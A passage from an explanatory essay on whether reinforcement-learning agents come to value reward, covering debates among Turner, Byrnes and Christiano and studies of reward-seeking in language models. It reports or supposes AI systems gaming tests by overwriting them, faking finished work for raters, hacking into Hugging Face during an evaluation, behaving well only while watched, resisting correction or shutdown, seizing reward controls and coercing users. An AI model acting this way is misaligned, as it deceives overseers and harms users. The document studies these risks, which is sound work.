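Nobody in the exchange reported running the experiment, but Cannell's description fits how these programs work. The disagreement is therefore about which events can change an agent's values. If imagined rewards can, an agent can't protect its values by staying out of the maze, because thinking about the blueberry is enough to change them. Dreamer 4, which practices in imagination, is an extreme case. An agent could think about the blueberry and still prefer raspberries if only actual rewards can change its values, just as taking drugs changes people's values but thinking about drugs doesn't. Even an agent that learns from imagination has to predict the reward correctly, and MuZero's predictions became unreliable for behavior far from its own.

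Whether an agent comes to pursue reward also depends on how training applies it. One participant noticed that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 paper, seems to imply the opposite of Turner's prediction, that an agent that loves raspberries would fetch the blueberry to protect that love. Byrnes attributed the conflict to different types of training. If training scores the whole policy at the end of each episode, much as evolution selects whole animals, a high score preserves everything in the policy, including the love of raspberries. If training updates values during the episode, the reward reinforces whatever the agent was just doing. Another participant proposed telling an agent which kind of update each episode would use. If the agent collected more reward in episodes that scored the whole policy, it would presumably understand its own training well enough to manipulate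 it.

### Reward and the task differ in ordinary data

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, thought that Turner had put too much weight on exploration. An agent has to explore to discover wireheading, but it can learn from ordinary training data that reward and task completion differ, unless the designers go to extraordinary lengths to make them match. An agent that understands the world well enough can exploit these differences, and will then earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Christiano expects training to favour this reward-seeking behaviour over time.

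Suppose an agent can complete 80 percent of its tasks, and a human rater approves 95 percent of completed work. If the agent admits every failure and gets no reward for it, its average reward is 0.76. If it makes its failures look finished and the rater approves a fifth of them, the average rises to $0.76 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.80$. The advantage is small, but it recurs in everyday work, and the agent can gain it without pressing a reward button.

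Turner replied that a higher score explains why a change would be useful to an agent, but not how the change would come about. An agent that learns to leave mazes has to represent walls and exits to choose its moves, but nothing similar forces it to represent the location in computer memory where the reward is stored. The agent's training data also depend on its behavior, so if it never tries a deception that would earn reward, that reward can't teach it to deceive.

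Byrnes replied that deliberate avoidance can preserve an agent's values even if reward and task are imperfectly correlated, provided early experience establishes those values before the exceptions become important. Another participant pointed out that the kind of exception matters. An agent can avoid seizing control of its reward if that is the only situation where reward and task differ, but it can't avoid the exceptions if asking what will please the rater would earn slightly more reward on almost every task. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that they often aren't. For example, many training methods penalise complexity or large changes, which can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

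Christiano's point seems strong for agents that learn from human ratings, especially since even rare exceptions made a large difference in CoinRun. But his argument doesn't show that the agent would value the reward signal. The agent in the example would have learned to aim at the rater's approval, which is a fact about a person, so it might not value a plan that bypassed the rater and set the reward directly.

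### How long a situation stays unfamiliar

In 2025 Byrnes added an argument for convergence. If an agent keeps learning after release, then each time it tries something new in an unfamiliar situation, the reward corrects its values, and they are more accurate the next time. With a learning rate of 0.1, 22 visits remove 90 percent of an error. A continually learning agent therefore doesn't act mainly on guesses left over from training.

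He names two exceptions. The first is an action that can't be undone, which may leave the agent no later chance to use the correction. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* gives the examples of an agent copying itself to outside computers and rewriting its own reward function. The second is deliberate avoidance, since a situation the agent never enters stays unfamiliar.

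His example of a reward button shows how an agent might come to value something close to the reward signal but not the signal itself. A wire runs from a red button through the wall to the agent's reward calculator. An agent that has often received reward when someone pressed the button will probably want the button pressed, and may try to gain control of it. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire, even if it has a drawer full of similar buttons and knows exactly how they work. If it ever did so, the reward would change its values and it would want to do it again. Before then, its existing values may lead it to see short-circuiting the wire as damaging the thing it values most.

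A reader found this balance too delicate. A very simple agent might be happy with a video of someone pressing the button. A somewhat more capable one would insist on the real button, and the reader saw no reason why a still more capable one wouldn't turn to the wire. Byrnes answered that continual learning would teach the agent not to settle for the video, because no reward follows it. Using the wire would bring a reward, so his argument there depends on the agent never trying it. Avoiding wireheading also does not guarantee safety, because an agent that seized the button and kept people away from it would be dangerous even if it never touched the wire.

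### Evidence from language models

Language models have learned to exploit their rewards, which is known as reward hacking. A standard example is a model that is supposed to write a program that passes a set of tests, but instead replaces the tests with code that always reports success. This behavior shows that the model could earn reward without doing the intended task, but it doesn't show why the model did so. The model may be pursuing a high score, or it may have learned a habit that happened to produce one.

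*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, tries to separate these explanations. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that forms beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and aims for the grader's approval instead of the behavior its designers intended. It cites earlier studies in which several frontier models, at intermediate stages of training and without special prompting, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

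That is evidence that trained systems sometimes think about reward, but weaker evidence that they value it. A student who asks what the examiner is looking for may want the mark, or may be trying to find out what the question means. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies how rewarding misbehavior affects models trained to have a particular character, makes a similar distinction in its measurements. A second model reads the private reasoning of an assistant whose user claims to be one of its graders. It records separately whether the assistant mentions the grader, whether it treats the grader's wishes as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test.

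What an agent learns from reward hacking matters more than the hacking itself. Byrnes expects an agent that repeatedly benefits from small, unnoticed violations to learn that breaking rules unnoticed is good in general, and to become bolder. Developers can fix the problem by repairing faulty programming tests if the agent learns only to exploit those tests, but not if it also learns to deceive people.

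In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They concluded that about 700 agents took part and that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they could pass only by deceiving the scorer.

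An agent that wanted only to complete its task would have had little use for this information once it knew the task was impossible, so the finding suggests an interest in the score itself. However, some agents risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to help the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score wouldn't do. In their reasoning, the agents also expressed a general inclination to help their peers. A mixture of motives seems to fit the evidence better than pure reward-seeking. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behavior, and they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

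Researchers have also begun to test whether language models can resist training by limiting what they explore.

These systems are language models, not the model-based agents that Byrnes and Cannell were discussing. They produce text from a policy and don't normally score imagined plans with a learned value function. Developers train them with policy-gradient methods, so the evidence bears more directly on Turner's claim as he restricted it in 2023. It is still an imperfect test of that claim, because Turner acknowledged that he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before it receives its first reward.

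Another difference, according to Byrnes, is that pretraining turns observations of human behavior directly into human-like behavior, while learning from reward alone does not. When a model in pretraining observes that the next letter of a text is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. An agent that learns only from reward can watch someone queue for ice cream and learn what queues are for without acquiring any wish to queue. Byrnes therefore takes the friendly behavior of current language models as some evidence about those models, but as very little evidence about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement.

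### When values follow reward too closely

Convergence would be good if the reward function captured what its designers wanted. Byrnes doubts that anyone can write such a function. His *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* responds to a 2025 proposal by the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They suggested that a user could ask an agent to help them get fitter, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would correct the reward function over time.

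Suppose the reward counts the steps that a wearable tracker records. A user who walks a lot might record 10,000 a day, but a tracker strapped to a paint shaker that jolts it twice a second would record 172,800. An agent with accurate value estimates would prefer the shaker, and more training would only make it more certain. Byrnes also imagines the agent forcing the user to exercise, or drugging the user to lengthen the recorded sleep. The user's feedback doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can get positive feedback by threatening people.

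So far, developers have dealt with specification gaming by watching what an agent does, changing the reward function and retraining the agent. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing impressive results, until agents plan well enough to treat corrections as an obstacle. An agent could then behave well while anyone was watching and act on its values once no one could correct it.

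The limiting case is wireheading, in which an agent takes permanent control of its reward signal. If the agent's values are accurate, no other plan it could carry out would score higher. The outside world would still matter to the agent, because it would have to prevent people from switching it off.

If values converge, anyone can read the reward function and think about which strategies would score highly. This gives designers a starting point for predicting what the agent will do, but it has limits, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't let a person predict the moves of a program that plays better.

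### When the updates stop

Since continued updating leads towards specification gaming, Byrnes considers stopping the updates to an AGI's values while its world model keeps learning. One drawback is that the result depends on the order of events. If Turner's agent had found a blueberry before its first raspberry, it might have protected its preference for blueberries for the rest of its existence. An AGI that locks in its values could likewise preserve whatever its training instilled first, which may depend on the network's design, the order of tasks or even its random initial weights. Byrnes calls this problem minor because designers might still make reasonable guesses.

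Byrnes is more worried about how fuzzy concepts extend to new cases, which he calls concept extrapolation. Suppose an AGI values being helpful without manipulating people, and it could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. The act fits some associations of "helpful" and violates others. A person would think it over, notice how different aspects of it felt and form an opinion. Those feelings are new rewards that would adjust the person's values. An AGI whose values no longer update would have no such guidance. He suggests that it might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or develop new concepts that start with a value of zero and leave it indifferent.

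He thinks people underestimate this difficulty because of an illusion. When they ask whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing", they check whether it seems good to them. The concept appears to extend perfectly because they use their own moral sense to judge each case, whereas an AGI would have only the associations it had learned.

An obvious objection is that language models already answer such questions sensibly. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the questions aren't truly new to the models. One reader disagreed with him more fundamentally, arguing that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning rather than innate feelings, and that a system can learn it from text. His example was equal concern for all people, which was rare before the eighteenth century but which some people now feel deeply.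 He would rather see the world run by a being with the morals of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, than by a randomly chosen person. He also doubted that people extend their own concepts well, given how modern morality would look to an ancient Egyptian.

Byrnes accepted that current language models are basically fine, and credited this mainly to their imitation of human text. He expects reinforcement learning to become more influential, and a later type of AGI not to rely on imitating humans at all. Their disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of system developers will build.

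Researchers also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Some expect an AGI with badly extended concepts to wipe out humanity, while others expect it to drift gradually or to produce a future that is good but not as good as it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the first view but admits he has no crisp argument for it.

### Updating some values but not others

A similar-looking remedy in ordinary machine learning is to stop training before a network begins to fit the noise in its data. Byrnes considers this too crude because it assumes that the agent learns what the designers want before it learns the loopholes. He expects the opposite order in some important cases. For example, the agent may learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the penalty comes immediately after someone catches the agent and gets annoyed. Stopping early would then preserve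 the wrong value.

Byrnes prefers to limit particular updates to the AGI's learned values. In one version, developers find a concept such as human flourishing inside the AGI's network and set its value very high by hand. They then modify the learning algorithm so that this value can't fade and no other value can grow to match it. The AGI can still acquire useful habits and tastes, as long as they stay too weak to override the main goal. Byrnes proposed a plan like this in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it, because it relies entirely on one concept that may generalize badly to new situations.

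Suppose an agent gains 1 by breaking a rule and loses 10 if it is caught. If it is caught 5 percent of the time, the average reward for breaking the rule is $1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, so it learns to value doing so. That value rises towards 1 as the agent gets better at choosing occasions when it won't be caught. Like this one, almost every reward function in the research literature depends only on observable behavior and events.

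Most people respond differently. In a thought experiment by Byrnes, an all-powerful being offers someone a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would find out, yet the person refuses, and doesn't gradually learn to accept such offers. Byrnes argues that thinking about the victims is unpleasant in itself, so the reward depends on the person's thoughts as well as on events. If that thought reduces the reward by 2, the net reward for an unnoticed violation is $1 - 2 = -1$.

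The brain has to learn which thoughts should have this effect. Byrnes proposes that part of it learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch. The learning rate of this part is zero when nobody is present, but it still responds to thoughts. Otherwise, years of thinking about absent people without seeing a face would teach it that they aren't people, and compassion for them would fade.

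The same mechanism can preserve mistakes. A person who is terrified of spiders may remain so after thousands of encounters with harmless ones, because the learned prediction triggers the fear and the fear then seems to confirm the prediction. Designers would have to decide in advance which reactions to protect this way. Rewards that depend on thoughts aren't necessarily safe, and Byrnes thinks one of them, curiosity, makes misalignment worse. He acknowledges that his account of the brain is a conjecture, and Christiano doubts that people are reinforcement learners in any simple sense.

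A critic of the thought experiment suspected that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep accepting the offers, and attributed much of human cooperation to police and mutual dependence. Byrnes largely agreed, but his argument requires only that some people be dependably compassionate, which would prove that such a reward function can exist.

Other readers questioned whether limiting updates would be enough. One pointed out that no perfect amount of updating exists, because an agent can exploit errors in its reward function and misapply its concepts at the same time. He also argued that a capable planner would work around an isolated scruple, just as a commuter who dislikes a foul-smelling passage may put on a mask and walk through it. An agent that dislikes misleading people might likewise look for ways to mislead them that don't trigger the dislike. To last, the scruple would have to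 apply to the agent's whole future, including plans to remove the scruple.

Another reader compared an AGI to a child, whose character takes years to form, and suggested treating the reward function as the starting point of an upbringing. Byrnes agreed that values depend on both experience and reward, but thinks no upbringing can make up for a bad enough reward function. An AGI that keeps learning will also spend most of its existence in the outside world, where its programmers can't choose what it learns.
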